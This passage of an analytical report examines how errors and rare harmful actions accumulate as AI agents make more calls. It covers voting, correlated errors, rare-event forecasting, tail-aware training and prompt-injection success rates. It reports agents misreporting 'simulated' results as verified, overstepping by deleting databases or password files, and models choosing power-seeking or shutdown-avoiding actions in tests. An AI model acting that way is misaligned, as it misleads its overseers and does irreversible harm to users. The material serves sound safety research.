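Self-conditioning makes no difference under the p^N formula, because the first mistake already fails the task. When a run could still recover from a mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely. It also matters for safety, because the agent takes more wrong actions after a mistake than it otherwise would.

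For models that don't reason first, Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns from the conversation reduced the problem. That may not carry over to agents that act on files and databases. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that those experiments used artificial histories with no environment behind them, so they could not separate a mistake in the record from its effects in the world. In another experiment it describes, agents retried from a history with the failed step removed. They repeated the failed call more often than under the other treatments and succeeded no more often. If the shop's agent has damaged a file, deleting the mention of it from the conversation doesn't repair the file, and it removes the agent's record of the damage.

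### Long tasks with tools

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, over 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. A score that gives credit for partly completed tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work. Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls.

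Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would imply, and they attribute this to positively correlated errors. That explanation does not work as stated, because clustered errors make flawless runs more common when the error rate per step is fixed. The conclusion also depends on how much longer the long tasks are than the short ones. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they assumed a factor of four, which predicts 33% success on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The actual success rate was 22%. But those tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and a factor of six predicts 19%.

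A different result fits better with Zhao's experiments. The share of runs in which the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But the short and long tasks had different first subtasks, and those in the long tasks may have been harder, so this is only a hint that the prefix assumption fails for agents as well.

The study also compared a plain loop with a scaffold that let the agent write notes to itself and included them in every later call. On the longer tasks, the notes lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. The largest drop, 0.14, was for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to the steps and space the notes used. Each run had a limit of 120,000 input tokens, so the notes left less room for the task. Cheaper calls would allow a higher limit,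 which might reduce the losses. A higher limit would not help if the notes were also preserving mistakes, which the experiment did not examine.

### Where faults enter failed runs

Mistakes can persist in many parts of an agent's work besides its notes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples such as a missing filter in a database query or a plan based on a wrong diagnosis. Later steps reuse the error as if it were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong. As the work grows more complicated, agents tend to patch the latest problem instead of checking their initial assumptions.

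Wang and colleagues traced such faults through 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault that led to the failure first appeared and what happened to it afterwards. No people annotated the same runs with the same instructions, so nobody knows how closely human annotations would match Claude's. Older human labels of the decisive mistake existed for 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the fault's first appearance within one step of the label.

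In those 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. Across all 95, the most common kinds were bad decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). The early median does not by itself show that the hazard falls during a run. A low and constant hazard would put the typical fault about halfway through, but a fault that lengthens its run will appear to have come early, and the sample excludes runs that succeeded.

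In 68 of the failed runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent whose job was to verify an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The lack of full repairs is weak evidence about how often agents repair faults, because Wang and colleagues chose for each run the fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any fault an agent had fully repaired. The figures on ignored evidence are more informative because they show that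 information that could have exposed the error was often already in the record, but they don't measure how often agents use such evidence successfully.

More calls would not necessarily have helped. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so going back to a saved point would have repeated the fault.

Some failures came from outside the agents. A text search of one full collection found that the model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

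### When an accumulated error becomes harm

A wrong belief in an agent's record does no damage until the agent acts on it. Suppose a shop's agent decides at step 14 that every order with two entries in the payment log was charged twice, when some of the second entries only record a delayed confirmation. While the agent is editing its own copy of the code, the mistake only wastes time. If it has permission to issue refunds, it starts refunding customers who were never overcharged.

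How much damage the error does then depends on how long the run continues. If the agent issues a refund at one step in ten, a limit of 75 steps allows about six refunds after the misreading, and a limit of 2,000 allows about 199. A higher step limit gives the agent more chances to discover its mistake, but also more time to act on it. Which effect matters more depends on whether later steps check the mistaken belief or rely on it.

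Undoing the damage from an agent's mistaken belief is harder than correcting the belief. Wang and colleagues note that when a scaffold returns an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent's external actions are not undone, and it may repeat them, including payments. Ordinary software guards against duplicates by attaching an identifying key to each request. But an agent's model rewrites the request each time, possibly in different words, so a key based on the original request may not match the new one.

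An irreversible action can also do all its harm at once, with no build-up of errors. A single call deleted PocketOS's database. Long runs matter in such cases mainly because they give the agent more chances to make the wrong call.

The agents in the 95 failed runs were answering questions and writing programs in closed test environments, and none of the runs had any effect outside, so they offer no evidence on how often accumulated errors cause harm. The agent that renamed its account comes from a different collection, set in a simulated software company. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator and so could change user accounts. It waited 81 turns for Alex Turner's reply because it wrongly believed the question had reached Turner.

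Two of the agent's observations had contained evidence that something was wrong. The waiting did no further damage, but the agent used none of those 81 turns to check who had received the message. Resetting the agent would not have been enough either, because the chat system would still have listed its account under Turner's name.

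## How repeated calls can correct errors

Extra calls can also catch an error before the agent acts on it. The simplest method is to put the same question to a model several times and take the most common answer. If each call is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³,

assuming the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree. An error rate of 1% becomes about 0.03%. On a task with 1,000 steps that must all be right, an agent that makes one call per step succeeds in about 0.004% of runs. With three votes per step it succeeds in 74%, and with five votes in 99%. After a 13-fold price fall, three votes per step cost less than a quarter of what single calls used to.

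If the calls share a tenth of their errors, they all make the same mistake on 0.1% of steps, while their remaining errors are still independent. A majority of three is then wrong on about 0.12% of steps, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps falls from 74% to 29%. Five votes per step raise it to about 37%, and more votes cannot raise it above that, because voting cannot correct errors that every call makes.

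### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution themselves do well with up to five or six discs but fail almost completely with more.

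In this experiment, each call made a single move. The scaffold gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. No call included the earlier conversation, so old mistakes could not accumulate in the prompt, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the puzzle grew. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Another model made fewer errors but would have cost more over the whole task.

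The scaffold kept asking for votes on each move until one answer led every other by k. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring a lead of two votes lets through one error in about 9,800 steps, and requiring a lead of four lets through one in about 96 million. To finish without an error at least 90% of the time, the scaffold needs a lead of two for a task of 1,000 steps and four for a million. The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. In this example, a task 1,000 times as long takes about 2,000 times as many calls, or 4.1 million instead of 2,000.

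This favourable growth depends on keeping the subtasks tiny. If one call has to make many moves, its vote helps only if every move is right, which becomes rare as moves are added. By the same formulas, giving each call 100 moves of the million-step task would roughly double the cost, and giving it 1,000 would raise the cost more than 10,000-fold.

The scaffold also discarded any response that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair it. Long responses were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for short ones, but they were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The filter was useful mainly because it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which had been well above what independent errors would produce.

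With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The hardest step took 18 votes. In two sample responses to that step, the model mistook the bottom disc on one peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the scaffold counted the responses as two separate wrong answers. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest, and they warn that a single such step can ruin a long task.

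### What ordinary work lacks

There is a known way to divide the puzzle into steps. Each step has one right answer under the given strategy, the current position contains everything needed to find it, and a program can compare two answers character by character. A wrong vote also has no effect until the scaffold settles on a move. An ordinary program could solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether models can carry out a plan reliably and left planning mostly to future work. In a small trial on multiplication, the models also voted on how to divide the problem, and they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

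In the shop's double-charge repair, nobody knows in advance which steps are necessary, and two good repairs will rarely be identical, so a scaffold cannot choose a repair just by counting matching answers. The steps also depend on one another, so an agent that starts from a wrong diagnosis can vote correctly on every later step and still repair the wrong routine. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a sales-tax decision into five subtasks and notes that a wrong classification can bias the later reasoning about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that when agents interact with an environment, errors tend to cascade instead of being outvoted.

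### When more votes lower accuracy

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer each multiple-choice question many times and took a majority vote. On high-school physics, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased. They attribute this to a mix of easy questions, where the model's most common answer is right, and hard ones, where some wrong answer is more common. Extra votes push accuracy towards 100% on the easy questions and towards zero on the hard ones.

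In the invented example below, every question has two possible answers. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. A single call is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 37% | 68% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 100% | under 0.1% | 50% |

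The gains on easy questions come quickly and run out, while the losses on hard ones continue. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of calls in such cases. If a share α of the questions is easy, and a call is right with probability p₁ on easy questions and p₂ on hard ones, it is about

K* = 2 ln[(α/(1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the example, K* is 5.9. Going from five votes to 1,001 would cost a builder about 200 times as much and make the system less accurate than a single call.

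Later work supports the mechanism, but voting does not always lower average accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) took 64 votes on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single call, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

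With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this the modal ceiling and conclude that votes settle within a few dozen calls. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models with up to 30 calls per question. On school mathematics, the chance that at least one call was right rose from 34% to 54%, but voting accuracy barely improved. To use those extra right answers, a scaffold needs a verifier that can recognise them.

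These tests mostly used small models answering without much reasoning. Fewer questions are hard for stronger models, but their wrong answers may be harder to detect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not help, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain majority vote.

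The errors that calls to one model share come from the model's average error on each question, not from contact between the calls. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors from separate calls to the same model were almost uncorrelated after subtracting that average. The 0.1% of steps that every voter got wrong in the opening example are therefore best understood as steps on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Voting succeeded on the million-step puzzle because the right answer was the most common one at every step, including the one that took 18 votes.

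### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

Adding a second model helps if its most common answer is right where the first model's is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated calls to the best single model with calls to six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated calls and 0.42 between different models. With three votes each, combining different models beat repeated calls by about 2.7 percentage points on average. On a set of mathematics problems where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

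In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject items such as programs and factual claims. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind each vote, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated calls to one model, and a majority vote among three copies was hardly better than a single copy. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families.

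If all voters have the same accuracy p and the same hidden correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of votes leaves an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ρ = 0.6, voters who are each wrong 20% of the time still produce a majority that is wrong 14% of the time. Voters who are each wrong 1% of the time leave an error rate of about 0.13%, close to the 0.1% that no number of votes could remove in the opening example. So the assumption that voters share a tenth of their errors is not a pessimistic one, at least if correlations measured on harder judgements also apply to easy steps.

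Different models make the same errors partly because they have similar origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models. On the larger of its two leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, underlying architecture or size. Accuracy was still linked to similar errors after allowing for those factors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed. Using models from two companies may therefore provide less diversity than a builder expects.

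Lower correlation is also worth little if the second model is less accurate. The chance that two reviewers both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In a test of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. By the formula, two reviewers who each err 10% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 are both wrong on 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one with a reviewer who errs 15% of the time, at a correlation of 0.26, gives 4.3%.

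Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. In Chen's tests on a hard set of questions, votes among three models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

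A vote among models cannot produce the right answer if every model is wrong. Chen measured how often this happens in a pool of up to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All of the models failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, and all 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed the same 7.9%, though these rates represent only 17 and 5 failed problems. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. But when the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, they all failed the same 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests may hide shared failures because some model is likely to pick the right option by luck. An agent repairing software has no list of options, so the free-response figure is probably the better guide.

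Some evidence on real repairs comes from *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), which ran 30 versions of a coding agent, all using Anthropic's Claude models, on 55 software faults. At least half the versions failed on each of 23 faults (42%), and all 30 failed on some faults. The average version failed on 36%, so a vote would have had no clear advantage over one agent. The versions differed only in model size, feedback and random variation, and a pool of models from several companies might do better. Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to be a poor substitute. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned each voter a different mathematical strategy, but this did not solve the problem of shared errors.

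Choosing models for their diversity brings a small benefit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. Giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones is a poor strategy in an exam, but it may be a good one for an agent about to delete a file, provided the scaffold stops when there is no majority.

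### Slips and shared misjudgements

Voting lowers risk if the right answer is the most common one at the steps that matter, the scaffold can recognize equivalent answers, and it collects the votes before acting. For example, having eight calls each propose a refund and then issuing only one is safer than running eight agents that each issue refunds. The calls also need correct information, because voting cannot correct for a false report that was given to all of them.

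A builder can require more than a majority for dangerous actions. Li and Hai show that the best threshold becomes stricter as wrongly approving something does more harm relative to wrongly rejecting it. Compared with majority voting, choosing the threshold this way and allowing for correlation between votes cut their measure of loss by about 16%. Most of the improvement came from accounting for the harm each kind of error does. The shop could require five out of five votes for a refund and pass every other case to a person. This rule would send more legitimate refunds for review, and it wouldn't catch a mistake that all five calls share.

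If one of the five calls misreads an order number, the other four will probably read it correctly and outvote it. But if the model tends to count every entry in the payment log as a separate charge, all five calls may approve a refund that the shop does not owe. A sixth call to the same model would probably make the same mistake. The payment provider's record of what the customer paid would expose the mistake, because it doesn't depend on how the model reads the log.

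The same arithmetic applies when the agent oversteps its permissions. If, in 10% of calls, a model would choose to delete a folder it should keep, a majority vote across three independent calls would delete it 2.8% of the time. If the model would choose deletion in 60% of calls, the majority vote would delete the folder 65% of the time, and with 101 calls deletion is almost certain. In Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying test, voting would protect the passwords from a product that occasionally deletes them, but not from one that usually does.

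## How rare harmful actions become likely as calls multiply

An agent that does something disastrous once in a million calls will probably behave well in every test its developer runs. If call i has probability pᵢ of a harmful action, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n calls is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "aggregate risk" for the probability of at least one harmful action in n calls. If every call has the same small probability p of producing a harmful action, the aggregate risk is about 1 − exp(−np), and the expected number of harmful actions is np. The table assumes that p is one in a million.

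| Calls per task | Risk per task | Expected harmful actions in 100,000 tasks | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% | 2 | 2% |
| 260 | 0.026% | 26 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 86% |

To keep the risk per task constant, the rate of harmful actions per call has to fall in proportion to the rise in the number of calls. If a task grows from 20 calls to 2,000, a rate of one harmful action in a million calls has to fall to one in 100 million. If prices fall 13-fold a year and a builder spends all the savings on extra calls, the model's rate has to fall 13-fold every year too. Otherwise a monitor has to catch more of the harmful actions, which usually means more false alarms.

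Exposure rises less if many of the extra calls cannot act on anything. In the shop's 2,000-call repair, the ten runs that edit code contain 750 steps, and most of the other calls only read, comment or monitor, so exposure rises about 37-fold instead of 100-fold. Keeping only the best of the ten repairs does not reduce exposure.

Some scaffolds put no limit on n. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) models agents that start other agents, each with a 0.5% chance of doing harm. If each agent starts an average of 0.6 others with permission to act, about 1.2% of runs cause harm. If each starts 1.4, about 52% do. Cutting each agent's chance of harm by a factor of 500 lowers that only to 51%, because about half the runs never stop growing. These figures are calculated, not measured on real agents, but they show why a safer model can't make up for a scaffold without a limit.

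### Why an average rate misleads

The expected number of harmful actions depends only on the average of the pᵢ, however unequal they are. But a test can easily get that average wrong if a few situations account for most of it. Suppose one in 10,000 of the situations the shop's agent faces is dangerous, such as working in a folder with the only copy of some passwords. In those situations, each call has a 1% chance of deleting something vital, and in all others the chance is zero. The average is again one in a million. A test of 1,000 situations has a 90% chance of missing all the dangerous ones and giving an estimate of zero. But an agent that makes 75 calls in the dangerous folder has a 53% chance of deleting something vital.

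Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with no random variation, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to 64%, a difference between the models that could not be seen from one answer per request.

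The chance of a harmful answer also depended on how a request was worded. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised Llama's estimated chance of giving one from about one in eight million to 28%.

### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the worst cases in a large deployment, even though those cases don't appear in the test. They first give each test situation an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many outputs, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs. Unlike a pass or fail result, it shows how likely the model was to misbehave even when every output was harmless.

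They then look at the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one situation in n. In a deployment with n situations, the highest elicitation probability should be near Q(n). A test with 1,000 situations can estimate Q(1,000) but not Q(100,000), so the last step is to extrapolate to larger n.

To do that, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). In extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the highest values tend under fairly general conditions towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores tend towards the one called Gumbel. The share S of situations above a high score then approximately follows

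ln S = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the line through them gives the other two.

| Share of situations | −ln p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
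| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on power-seeking. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that tell a model its job. Under each prompt, the same model answered questions by choosing between two actions, one of which would increase its power, prevent its shutdown or copy important information elsewhere. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the harmful action under any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000.

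The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. In those cases, estimates of how many prompts in the larger set would cross 50% were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method.

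These results pool power-seeking with the other two behaviours, and choosing an answer to a question differs from taking an action. Jones and colleagues did not forecast the aggregate risk of power-seeking, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would seek power over 2,000 calls. They did forecast the aggregate risk of attempts at misuse, but their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. The largest deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and they assumed that tests and deployments contained the same mix of situations.

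That assumption can fail badly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and one of the larger errors was about 60-fold. They explain that the highest scores in a small test may come from common kinds of prompt, and a line through those scores does not account for a rarer and more dangerous kind.

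Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of situations into a small test and a large deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error without raising the risk in any situation. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error about 60-fold. It also reduced worst-case risk about as much as training directly to lower risk did. So far the evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks like this one.

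### Measuring rare harms with fewer samples

Measuring a rare event's probability directly takes an enormous number of samples. If the probability is p, an estimate from n samples has a relative error of about 1/√(np), so reducing the error to 10% takes n = 100/p. For a probability of one in 100,000, that is about ten million runs of the model, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same figure. For the one in 100 million that the shop would need, it is ten billion. Showing that the probability is below some limit takes fewer samples, since n samples without an event put it below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but the shop would still need 300 million calls without an event.

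Falling prices help developers test for rarer harms. If the price of a call and the acceptable rate of harm both fall 13-fold, the developer needs 13 times as many test calls but pays the same total.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to choose realistic test cases. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The resulting estimates of how often models would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

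OpenAI also tried it on agents, using 120,000 runs from its employees' coding agents. A second model imitated the tools, so the agents didn't act on real systems. When the second model had access to the original files and past tool responses, its imitation was good enough that another model asked to pick out the real runs did no better than chance.

Importance sampling can reach rarer events. The tester draws outputs x₁ to x_k from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the modification:

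estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/P*(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and P* are the probabilities of the output under the original and modified models. If the modified model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful output.

Angell and colleagues made their modified models by shifting the original model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. They tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

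In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a method that changes the model's weights and needs no starting examples of the event. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They also found that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by making small changes to earlier outputs, never produced events rarer than about one in 100,000.

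Yang and colleagues used two small models and events they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular words. Agents' runs will be harder because the correction P/P* is a product with one factor for every token, so small mismatches between the models can grow into large errors over a long run. For builders who rent a model and so can't change its weights, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a behaviour from prompts and responses alone.

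Attacking a model until it fails cannot replace any of these methods because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure does not show how likely that failure is.

### Training agents to avoid rare disasters

Ordinary training can make rare harm more common. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTask, a benchmark built from 1,295 harmless requests across 64 areas of business. In about 12% of episodes, a hidden hazard makes the obvious action likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe. The agent can find out by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

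Three small open models were trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training strengthens the behavior from attempts that scored above the group's average. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
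| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

GRPO made every agent less safe than it had been before training, because skipping the check pays better on average. Suppose acting at once earns 1 point, or −1 if the hazard is present, which happens 10% of the time. Checking first always earns 0.7. Acting at once then averages 0.8, so training on the average favours it. TAP, which stands for tail-aware post-training, replaces the average with

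(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr)),

where r is the reward and β is a negative number that sets how much the worst outcomes count. With β = −2, acting at once is worth only 0.07 and checking is still worth 0.7. TAP also rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, because otherwise its caution would fade as the attempts became more alike.

Larger penalties for harm did little to reduce it, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which cancels most of the increase. With penalties eight times as large, agents still caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous SafeTask episodes. Telling untrained models to check before changing or deleting data lowered harm by five to eight percentage points on SafeTask, but slightly raised it for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench.

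On CAPE-Bench, the chance that Qwen3-8B caused harm at least once in 16 runs of the same request rose from 38% to 74% with GRPO and fell to zero with TAP. In most tests, the model completed nearly as many hazard-free tasks with TAP as with GRPO, so the drop in harm did not come from refusing tasks.

With TAP, every model still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous SafeTask episodes. The hazards were also far more common than one in a million, and nobody has shown that the method works on leading models. But ordinary training failed, and any agent that learns from its average score could fail the same way, because a hazard too rare to affect the average may still occur many times in deployment.

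### Exposure to hostile text

Agents read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. Some of that material may contain instructions intended to mislead them, an attack known as prompt injection. Each call that reads outside material is another chance for such an attack to succeed. The expected number of successful attacks per task is roughly

calls that read outside material × share of that material that is hostile × chance that an attack succeeds.

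If 400 of the shop's 2,000 calls read new outside material, one item in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of attacks succeed, then an attack succeeds in about 0.04% of tasks. If only four calls per task read new outside material, the rate would be 0.0004%. These estimates may understate the effect of a long run, because the scaffold resends the conversation and later calls read the hostile text again.

Security testers usually report the chance that at least one of several attacks gets through. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for its successor, Opus 4.6, come from VentureBeat and cover the model working on a graphical desktop without extra safeguards. The other rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The last column shows the chance of at least one success that the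 single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
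| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not measure progress exactly, but success rates on the hardest published attacks seem to have fallen a lot. Other developers' models did worse on the September benchmark. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against the best of them 9.2% of the time and against most of them between 24% and 53% of the time.

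Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, especially over 100 or more attempts. This suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. Success also depends heavily on the setting. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, and most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred on graphical desktops. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that only Anthropic published how success rates rose with repeated attempts.

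Even a long record of failed attacks is limited evidence that a system is safe. An email assistant discussed by Willison (2026) withstood 6,000 attempts to mislead it, yet Willison still advises against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. If future attacks resembled those 6,000, their success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a more sophisticated attacker might succeed much more often.

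Builders could also spend the savings from cheaper inference on longer reasoning in each call, which doesn't add exposures. Jones and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which more computation at inference made models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's refusals. Those studies are only indirect evidence about how models respond to text hidden in a web page. Longer reasoning is not enough on its own, since attacks succeeded in 78.6% of the desktop tests on Opus 4.6 while it was using extended reasoning.

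### Harmful actions that cluster in a few runs

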